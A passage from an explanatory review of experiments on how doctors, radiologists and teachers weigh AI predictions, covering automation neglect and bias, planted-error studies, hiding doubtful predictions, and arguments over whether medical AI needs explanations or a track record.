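| Estimate moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

Weighted by their shares, these changes come to almost nothing, which matches the flat average.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the model was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists were raising their estimates but refusing to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding.

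The weight of 0.26 depends on an assumption about how radiologists treat overlapping information. A radiologist who knows that the model read the same X-ray might discount its prediction for that reason. The best-fitting equation assumes that radiologists make no allowance for the overlap, so such a discount would appear as neglect. A version that assumes they allow for the overlap correctly gives b = 0.53 and d = 1.02, though it fits the data much less well. Radiologists underweight the model's prediction in both versions.

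### Why the researchers would keep radiologist and model apart

Agarwal and colleagues then used the model's predictions to calculate whether each X-ray should be read by the model alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the prediction. The model alone did better than radiologists who saw its prediction when it gave a condition a very low probability, but when the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. As a result, there were few cases in which a radiologist should read the X-ray with the prediction.

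The best division of cases between radiologists and the model also depends on what a missed diagnosis costs compared with a radiologist's time, which the researchers put at $10 a patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the model should read almost every X-ray alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly and a miss cost $10,000, the model would still read 21% of the X-rays alone, and radiologists would read all the others with its predictions.

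So the case for separation depends on mistakes that training might reduce. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, and it assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment even if they knew they were seeing only certain cases.

The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and the researchers first released the paper in 2023. A more accurate model would strengthen the argument for letting it read images alone, and giving it too little weight would reduce accuracy more. The experiment can't show whether radiologists would give a better model more weight, or whether they have improved with practice. About 60% of the participants had already used AI tools for radiology.

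Another limitation is that the panel of five specialists who set the reference standard saw the clinical history, which the model did not, so some of the measured benefit of the history could come from participants reading the same notes as the panel. The findings held when the researchers used only the X-rays on which the panel was clear, and when they replaced the panel with the other participants' opinions, although both checks still rely on radiologists' opinions.

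### Who benefits

On average, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with predictions. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists in advance, which would let a hospital give the tool only to them. They studied 140 participants from the same experiment and 15 possible findings. Years of experience did not predict who would benefit, nor did specialising in chest radiology or having used AI tools before.

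Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant link between radiologists' skill and how much they benefited from AI when they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. Weaker radiologists had appeared to benefit more when both were measured on the same patients. This was largely because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will probably do better on a second reading of them, with or without help.

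The model's accuracy on the particular case mattered much more. Predictions reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points when the model's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard. Their error grew by 16.8 points when the probability was more than 80 points off, although that figure comes from only 371 readings. Radiologists can evidently give a model too little weight in general and still make a large error by following it. Experiments that deliberately include wrong predictions test this risk more directly.

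### The same test result under two names

Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate how informative each prediction was, but Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) could state it in the Danish experiment they report in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 primary care doctors descriptions of six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result and answered again.

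For a randomly chosen group, the result came from a urine dipstick, which Danish doctors use routinely. For the rest, it came from an imaginary AI tool that used the patient's records and the dipstick. Both were said to give a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones. A positive result from either should therefore double the odds of infection (80/40), and a negative one should cut them to a third (20/60).

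Doctors with the dipstick changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those with the AI tool changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the difference came from doctors who hardly changed their estimates. Of the doctors with the AI tool, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 6.7% of those with the dipstick.

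Huang and colleagues estimated weights with a similar equation, in which a weight of 1 is correct. Doctors gave the dipstick about the right weight, 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones. They gave the AI tool 0.87 for positive results and only 0.55 for negative ones. If a doctor's initial estimate is 50%, a negative result from the AI tool should lower it to 25%, but a weight of 0.55 lowers it only to about 35%.

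Even doctors who used the AI tool gave its negative results too little weight. The researchers attribute this to medical training, which teaches that the dipstick is better at ruling an infection out than at confirming one, while doctors have learned no such rule for the AI tool. The stated percentages contained the same information, but doctors responded as if positive and negative results were equally informative. This also affected treatment, as doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result from the AI tool than after one from the dipstick.

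The experiment also tested double counting. For three further patients, each doctor saw both a dipstick result and an AI result, which always agreed. The researchers told some doctors, with a reminder on every screen, that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and told the others that it had not. The first group should have changed their estimates by about 7.3 points less, but both groups changed them by practically the same amount. This is stronger evidence than the X-ray experiment gives, because the researchers controlled the overlap and told the doctors about it.

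Not all of the 41% is clearly a mistake. The doctors had years of experience with dipsticks, but knew the AI tool's accuracy only from the survey. Someone who suspects that a new tool will be less accurate than stated has a reason to revise their estimate less. Huang and colleagues point out that doctors who used the tool gave its positive results as much weight as the dipstick's, so these doctors don't seem to have distrusted its figures. Distrust may explain the third who mostly ignored the tool, since doctors who wrote comments such as "I don't trust AI yet" were more likely to be in this group. They gave the tool too little weight for its stated accuracy, but how far a doctor should believe the stated accuracy of an unfamiliar tool is a separate question.

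The doctors who ignored the tool did not appear to be worse doctors. Their clinics had similar records on antibiotic prescribing and avoidable hospital stays, but tended to use email and video consultations less.

### Rejecting a model that is nearly always right

In the two experiments described so far, the model was moderately accurate. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested software that was much more accurate than the doctors. Three professors and ten trainees at a Korean hospital looked at 100 images of eardrums and decided whether each showed a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they repeated the task with the software's answers on the screen, without probabilities or reasons. The software was right on 95 of the 100 images.

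| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the software | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| First diagnosis differed from the software's | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Of these, doctor rejected the software's answer | 26 (34.2%) | 30 (16.0%) | 48 (20.3%) |
| Doctor was right after rejecting it | 11 (42.3%) | 14 (46.7%) | 8 (16.7%) |
| Software was right in the rejected cases | 13–15 | 10–16 | 32–40 |
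| Accuracy with the software | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The published figures give only a range for how often the software was right when the doctor rejected its answer, because with three possible answers the doctor and the software can both be wrong. The range is calculated from the software's five mistakes.

Across all three groups, the doctors rejected 104 of the 499 answers that differed from their first diagnosis, and were right in 33 of those cases. The software was wrong in at least 32% of the answers they rejected but in only 4% of those they accepted, so they had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. However, the software was right in at least 55 of the 104 rejected cases, so the doctors would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer. Most of this lost accuracy came from the junior residents. Rejecting answers made little difference to the professors'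 accuracy and may have slightly improved the senior residents'.

The count leaves out another 33 wrong decisions. In these, the doctor's first diagnosis was correct and matched the software's, but three months later the doctor gave a different answer with the software's correct diagnosis on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute these decisions to ordinary variation in a doctor's judgement over time. They are still overrides, and including them lowers the share of correct overrides to about a quarter.

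When these doctors disagreed with the software, they adopted its answer 79% of the time. The juniors gained 32 points and the professors 11, whereas Yu and colleagues found no clear advantage for weaker or less experienced radiologists. This may be because the ear software was so much more accurate than the doctors that nearly all of them gained by deferring to it, and those who started with the lowest scores had the most room to improve.

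Several features of the study make the doctors look worse, or the software more helpful, than they might be in a clinic. The doctors typically spent three seconds on an image. They always read without the software first, so practice may account for part of their improvement with it. The researchers kept only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed some hard cases where overriding the software would have been sensible. The study included only three professors, so the differences by seniority are also uncertain.

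Doctors can also be willing to change their minds in response to a language model. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions. The doctors could change their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, and their scores rose by 18 percentage points. The study used a single case, and only 12% of the doctors had got the first question right before seeing the advice, so there was a lot of room to improve. It also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice.

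Goh and colleagues also describe two earlier trials in which doctors had access to a language model. In the diagnosis trial, the model alone did better than the doctors, but access to it did not significantly improve their performance. In the treatment trial, access did improve the doctors' performance, though they still did no better than the model alone.

### Older experiments, and what feedback might change

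Doctors who improve with a model but still do worse than the model alone fit a pattern found in experiments that predate current models. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that when people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, people did 0.74 standard deviations better with it than without it, but still 0.54 worse than the AI alone. As models overtake doctors on more tasks, more workplaces will resemble the experiments in which the combination did worse than the model.

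Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a model at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The experiments on bird pictures and fake hotel reviews fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis. Neither the type of participant nor showing people the model's confidence made a significant difference to the results.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the model was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported them in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. They found that only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session, no practice and about 30 cases. The Danish doctors could not learn from results either, because their patients were invented and had no true diagnosis.

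With feedback, the person and the AI together performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse without feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The evidence is stronger among experiments in which the AI also explained its predictions, where feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60.

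None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to side with the AI when it performed better, but only if they received informative signals about performance. Laboratory feedback arrives within seconds, but a radiologist may wait months for a biopsy result, and many patients never have a biopsy. Berger and colleagues expect people to learn less from feedback that is late or unreliable.

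## Experiments with wrong predictions planted among right ones

A good model makes few mistakes, so professionals who see its real output in an experiment have few chances to catch one. The ear software that Yi and colleagues tested was wrong on only five of 100 images. To test whether professionals notice errors, researchers therefore insert them on purpose. In the classic design, participants first see a run of correct outputs, which gives them a reason to trust the tool. Wrong outputs then appear among the right ones without warning, and the researchers count how often participants still give the correct answer.

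That count means little without a comparison, because a doctor who gets a hard case wrong after seeing a wrong prediction might have got it wrong anyway. The clearest comparison is with the same cases read without the tool. Some experiments instead compare wrong predictions with right ones. Others give everyone the same wrong answer but tell some participants that it came from a computer and others that it came from a person.

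### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

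| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these figures hold for the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of them, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. The suggestions were right on 70%. Because the inexperienced radiologists rejected a fifth of the right suggestions, they would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, even though they already accepted most of the wrong ones.

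According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. The radiologists might therefore have given some of the wrong answers even without it. Sánchez adds that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that nobody's health depended on the readings.

Two smaller experiments did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. There were only three readers at each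 level, so the differences between levels could largely reflect individual readers.

The other experiment, which Sánchez describes, concerned cancers that the AI failed to mark. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations that the researchers had chosen to include many AI errors. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy.

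### Doctors who saw how each patient turned out

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a faulty tool when they learn the result of every case. The study had 223 physicians, recruited online, each treat 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

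The first experiment involved 105 physicians. In both groups of patients, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for "high sensitivity" patients and 51 for the rest.

Physicians who followed the classification saw results that appeared to support it. At these rates, a physician would typically see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover but only 14 of the other 30, because fewer of the second group got the drug. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare the two groups using only patients who had taken the drug, 70% of whom recovered in each group. Physicians also left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated on average, so they saw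 little of how that group did without the drug.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of "low sensitivity" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. A typical physician treated 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, which is enough for a rough comparison, so a shortage of untreated patients can't explain the rating of 47.

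The physicians reasonably gave the AI's classification some weight at the start, because they had no other information about the patients and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. But they learned poorly from the results. That difficulty may have little to do with AI, because Vinas and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment with ordinary internet users, without presenting the classification as an AI's, and got much the same result.

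### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this on a larger scale with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Some teachers believed a colleague had proposed the grade, and others believed an algorithm had. The teachers did not see a run of correct grades beforehand to build trust.

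When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the algorithm label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague average. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, but the difference was not significant.

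Most of the teachers' failure to correct the grade had nothing to do with AI. The proposed grade was three points off in every case, so teachers left close to half of the harsh error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and slightly more than half when they thought an algorithm had. They left over 60% of the lenient error whichever label they saw.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offered this explanation for the harsh grades: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence". The data only partly support this. Teachers rated the colleague as more able than the algorithm in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have been partly justifying a choice they had already made.

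The extra deference to the algorithm was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the uncertainty ranges overlap.

### Doctors who set a dose before seeing the advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), doctors caught most of the planted errors. The researchers tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommended doses and could revise their own.

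The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, including the first, and two were unsafe because they involved extreme doses. The doctors also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44), so roughly two in five of the stops were unnecessary. The share of unsafe recommendations stopped rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior or second opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose. The harm from the unnecessary stops may be small, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a given sepsis patient and the doctor's own choice was often reasonable too.

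Unsafe advice could still influence a prescription. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the gap between the two doses. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors who moved most in response to unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at the AI screen after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors did not look at the patient's chart or monitor more than usual. They appear to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew about the patient, without investigating why the AI had recommended it.

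In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then argued for the AI's recommendation up to three times, following a script. Two junior doctors changed their minds and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

These errors were easier to catch than the wrong ratings on the mammograms because the doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had warned them that the AI had been tested only on past data. Doctors might well miss subtler errors more often.

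### Flawed advice from a language model

A chatbot's errors can be harder to spot because they come in fluent, plausible prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

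Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who never looked at the advice could not be misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

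In the trial, good advice unsurprisingly led to better diagnoses than bad advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. It also can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had received it.

### Hiding or flagging doubtful predictions

One way to keep wrong predictions from misleading people is to hide those most likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 American hospital clinicians. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. An AI model gave each condition a score, and the clinicians decided which to treat.

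Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six patients had at least one prediction the researchers had identified as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. A randomly chosen group of clinicians saw all the predictions. The rest saw a message in place of the potentially harmful ones, telling them that the model deferred to their judgement. The results below cover only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

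| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated patients who did not have the condition | Failed to treat patients who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Harmful predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Harmful predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about 11 points higher than when clinicians worked without AI. This matters because leaving acute respiratory failure untreated can do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

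Before the six cases with AI, clinicians in the second group had to acknowledge that a hidden prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still assumed it did, or that the conditions left on the screen came to mind more easily. The breast-screening readers who missed unmarked cancers may have made a similar mistake.

The increase in missed treatment is less certain than the benefit of hiding over showing. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue could explain some of the difference between those cases and the later ones. The comparison between hiding and showing doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups.

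A hospital would also find it harder to choose which predictions to hide. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system would have to guess which predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones.

Experience with such tools might help. Hiding predictions raised missed treatment by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors.

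Another option is to show every prediction with a warning on the doubtful ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors and advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case, based on the average verdict of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The method depends on the other models not making the same mistake. Shared mistakes may be less likely when researchers insert the errors than when language models make them on their own, since all five systems that Nkansah and colleagues tested failed on the same eight cases.

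### Why some experiments find too much weight and others too little

Agarwal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found that doctors gave a model's predictions too little weight, yet doctors in most of the planted-error experiments followed bad advice. A doctor can give a prediction too little weight and still be misled by it. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 40%, and a model then gives a positive result that is 16 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The chance should rise to 91%. A doctor who gives the result only half the weight it deserves (on the logarithmic scale that Agarwal and colleagues used) will reach 73%. Either way, the doctor thinks the disease is likely. If the result is one of the model's rare errors, a planted-error experiment will count the doctor as misled, even though the doctor showed automation neglect by giving the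 result too little weight.

Being misled by a wrong prediction is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. It shows that the professional gave the model some weight, which is sensible if the model is usually right.

The error rate explains part of the contrast, because it determines how much weight a tool's advice deserves. In the ChatGPT trials, the flawed advice was wrong in half the cases, and the classification that Vinas and colleagues used contained no information. A doctor who gave every tool the same moderate weight would trust that classification too much and the accurate tool in the Danish experiment too little. But none of these experiments randomly varied how often the tool was wrong, so they can't show how well professionals adjust when a tool gets worse.

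The studies better support the idea that experts resist wrong predictions when their own evidence is strong. Wrong suggestions had less effect on very experienced readers of mammograms and brain scans. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by ten among physicians, who train for longer. The intensive-care doctors, who could examine a patient and knew what a dangerous dose looked like, caught most of the errors, while the physicians who had only an AI's classification followed it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

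This can't be the whole explanation, though. The Greek teachers had a checklist of the correct answers and still corrected only about half of the error. Experience also makes people harder to persuade when the model is right. In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, professors rejected the ear software's answers more often than residents did, and at least half of the answers the professors rejected were right.

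Labelling advice as AI has no consistent effect on how professionals respond to it. Danish doctors responded less to an AI result than to an equally accurate dipstick test, which they had used for years. Greek teachers deferred more to an algorithm than to a colleague, but only when the grade was harsh.

A lack of feedback doesn't explain the difference either. The Danish doctors, who got no feedback, gave the AI too little weight, while the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues got feedback on every patient and gave it too much. That feedback was hard to learn from, however, because the physicians saw only what happened after the treatment they had chosen. Being told the right answer after each case, as in some of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed, may be more useful.

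Professionals may be less likely to follow a model if they commit to a judgement first, and some of the results fit this explanation. The Danish doctors and the intensive-care doctors recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and both groups often resisted it. The Greek teachers and the physicians given false classifications saw the output first and were strongly influenced by it. But the doctors in Goh and colleagues' study also answered first, and readily changed their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that the order in which radiologists read cases with and without predictions made no detectable difference to their accuracy. A direct test would be to show the same planted errors to two randomly assigned groups and ask only one of them for an answer beforehand.

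## Whether a prediction needs reasons

An unexplained output is a prediction or design that comes without reasons the professional can examine. In several of the experiments with planted errors, for example, doctors saw a rating or a mark on an image with no explanation. Reasons may help a professional tell good predictions from bad ones, but the professional can also have other grounds for relying on a model.

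A professional may have any of three grounds for relying on a prediction, with or without the others: reasons that a person can examine, a track record on similar cases, and an independent check of the result. Suppose software estimates a patient's chance of lung cancer at 87%. Her doctor might believe this because the software points to a lump with ragged edges, which the doctor can see and knows to be a bad sign. The doctor might instead believe it because about 87% of past patients with that score turned out to have cancer. Or the doctor might order a biopsy, after which it hardly matters how the software arrived at its number.

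### The case for a track record

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible reasons have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more lung cancer, and died more often, than the control group. Philosophers who defend unexplained models conclude that careful testing matters more than a good explanation,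 and that doctors who insist on a simpler but less accurate model will miss diseases that a better one would have caught.

This argument is stronger in some professions than in others. Structural engineers have detailed, well-tested models of loads and materials, so an engineer's reasons for a bridge design are good evidence that the bridge will stand. Medical theory is much patchier. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

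Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue more generally that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor using software to calculate chemotherapy doses doesn't need to know how it reaches each dose, but does need evidence that it is reliable. This evidence can come from testing the software against known answers and real data, checking that its results don't depend on a quirk of the model, looking at its history of use, and asking experts in the field to assess it.

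Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation can't replace this evidence. Developers often use a second program to explain a model that nobody can read directly, for example by producing a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered most. The doctor then needs a reason to think the heat map correctly represents the model, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect as the model. Explanations from language models are often fluent text, which has the same problem. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

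*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy.

### Where a track record runs out

A tool can be accurate on average but unreliable for unusual patients. Suppose a tool is right about 95% of 10,000 patients, but only half of the 100 who have had an organ transplant. Its accuracy without the transplant patients would be 95.5%, so their poor results barely change the overall figure. A doctor treating a transplant patient needs to know the tool's accuracy for that group, but many tools will have been tested on far fewer than 100 such patients. Reasons can help here. If the doctor can see that the tool relies heavily on white blood cell counts, and knows that this patient's drugs lower them, the doctor can anticipate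 the mistake without results from a hundred similar patients.

A model with a good record on one question can also be dangerous when used for another. Researchers found that a neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the extra care kept more of them alive. The network was right about who would die under normal practice, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go without intensive care would have put asthma patients in great danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

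Defenders of track records reply that the mistake would be using the network for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is true, but the test would be hard to run, because a hospital would have to keep some asthma patients out of intensive care to see what happened to them. This is the selective labels problem again, and here a person who can read the model may spot a danger that doesn't show up in the available outcomes.

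Track records also go out of date. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, gives the example of an algorithm that has learned to predict serious cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may keep predicting them after the danger has gone. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and nobody notices, because a patient who does well after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. They add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change how they work as they receive new data.

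A professional may also owe the client reasons. A patient facing surgery can reasonably ask why a model predicts that she has cancer. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give affected people clear and meaningful explanations.

Durán and Jongsma base their answer on the difference between being justified in believing a prediction and being justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the algorithm. The parents need to hear about the choice between the risk of infection and the risk of side effects, which a doctor can explain without being able to explain the algorithm.

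A doctor can tell a patient the software's track record. In the German screening study, doctors could have told a woman flagged only by the software that ten of the 861 women in that group had a confirmed cancer. That figure may be more useful to her than a heat map.

This answer works less well when a model recommends a treatment. Véliz and colleagues point out that a recommendation for chemotherapy may depend on hidden judgements about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. The patient might disagree with those judgements but has no way to find out. A model that only predicts what would happen under each treatment leaves more of the choice to her. Some hidden judgements remain, since even a diagnosis can depend on a view of what counts as a healthy body.

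### Treating the prediction as one piece of evidence

A professional who accepts that a model has a better track record must still decide what to do with their own opinion. Philosophers have long discussed the same question about human authorities. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers for AI: the model's output can replace the user's own reasons, or the user can add the output to those reasons.

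The argument for replacing your own judgement with the model's is that, if the model is more reliable than you are, any compromise between its view and yours risks making you less accurate. For example, the doctors who used the ear software that Yi and colleagues tested would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers.

Lange rejects replacing the user's own judgement with a model's prediction, for several reasons. The model may not account for something the user knows, and its impressive record may lead the user to assume that it accounts for everything. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, while a model often gives no such sign. And a doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained prediction has no other reasoning to put in its place.

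Lange therefore defends a "total evidence" view, in which a model's output is a strong reason for a belief but doesn't cancel the user's other reasons. In practice, users should defer to a proven model by default. They should withhold or revisit that deference if:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the model
- there is evidence that the model is biased or keeps making the same errors
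- a human or another model of comparable reliability disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the model plausibly did not consider

The 69-year-old woman in the German programme, whose cancer only the software flagged, is a test case for Lange's rule. The software was designed for screening mammograms, and nothing suggests a relevant bias. The radiologists had looked at the same image, so they probably had few reasons that the software lacked. But they were about as reliable as the software and caught some cancers that it missed. Under Lange's rule, the programme should therefore not defer to the software automatically.

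The rule doesn't specify what to do next. If the programme had gone back to the radiologists' opinion, it would have missed her cancer. Following the software would have meant recalling every woman in her position to find ten cancers. Weighing all the evidence means considering both readings together, and about 1.2% of women with this combination had cancer. Whether that justifies a recall depends on how likely cancer must be before the doctor recalls a patient. The programme instead sent the disputed images to a consensus meeting.

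So Lange's conditions are more useful for deciding when to look again than for deciding who is right. There is also some tension in the account. Describing the model's output as one reason among others suggests giving it more or less weight, but the rule allows only deferring or not deferring.

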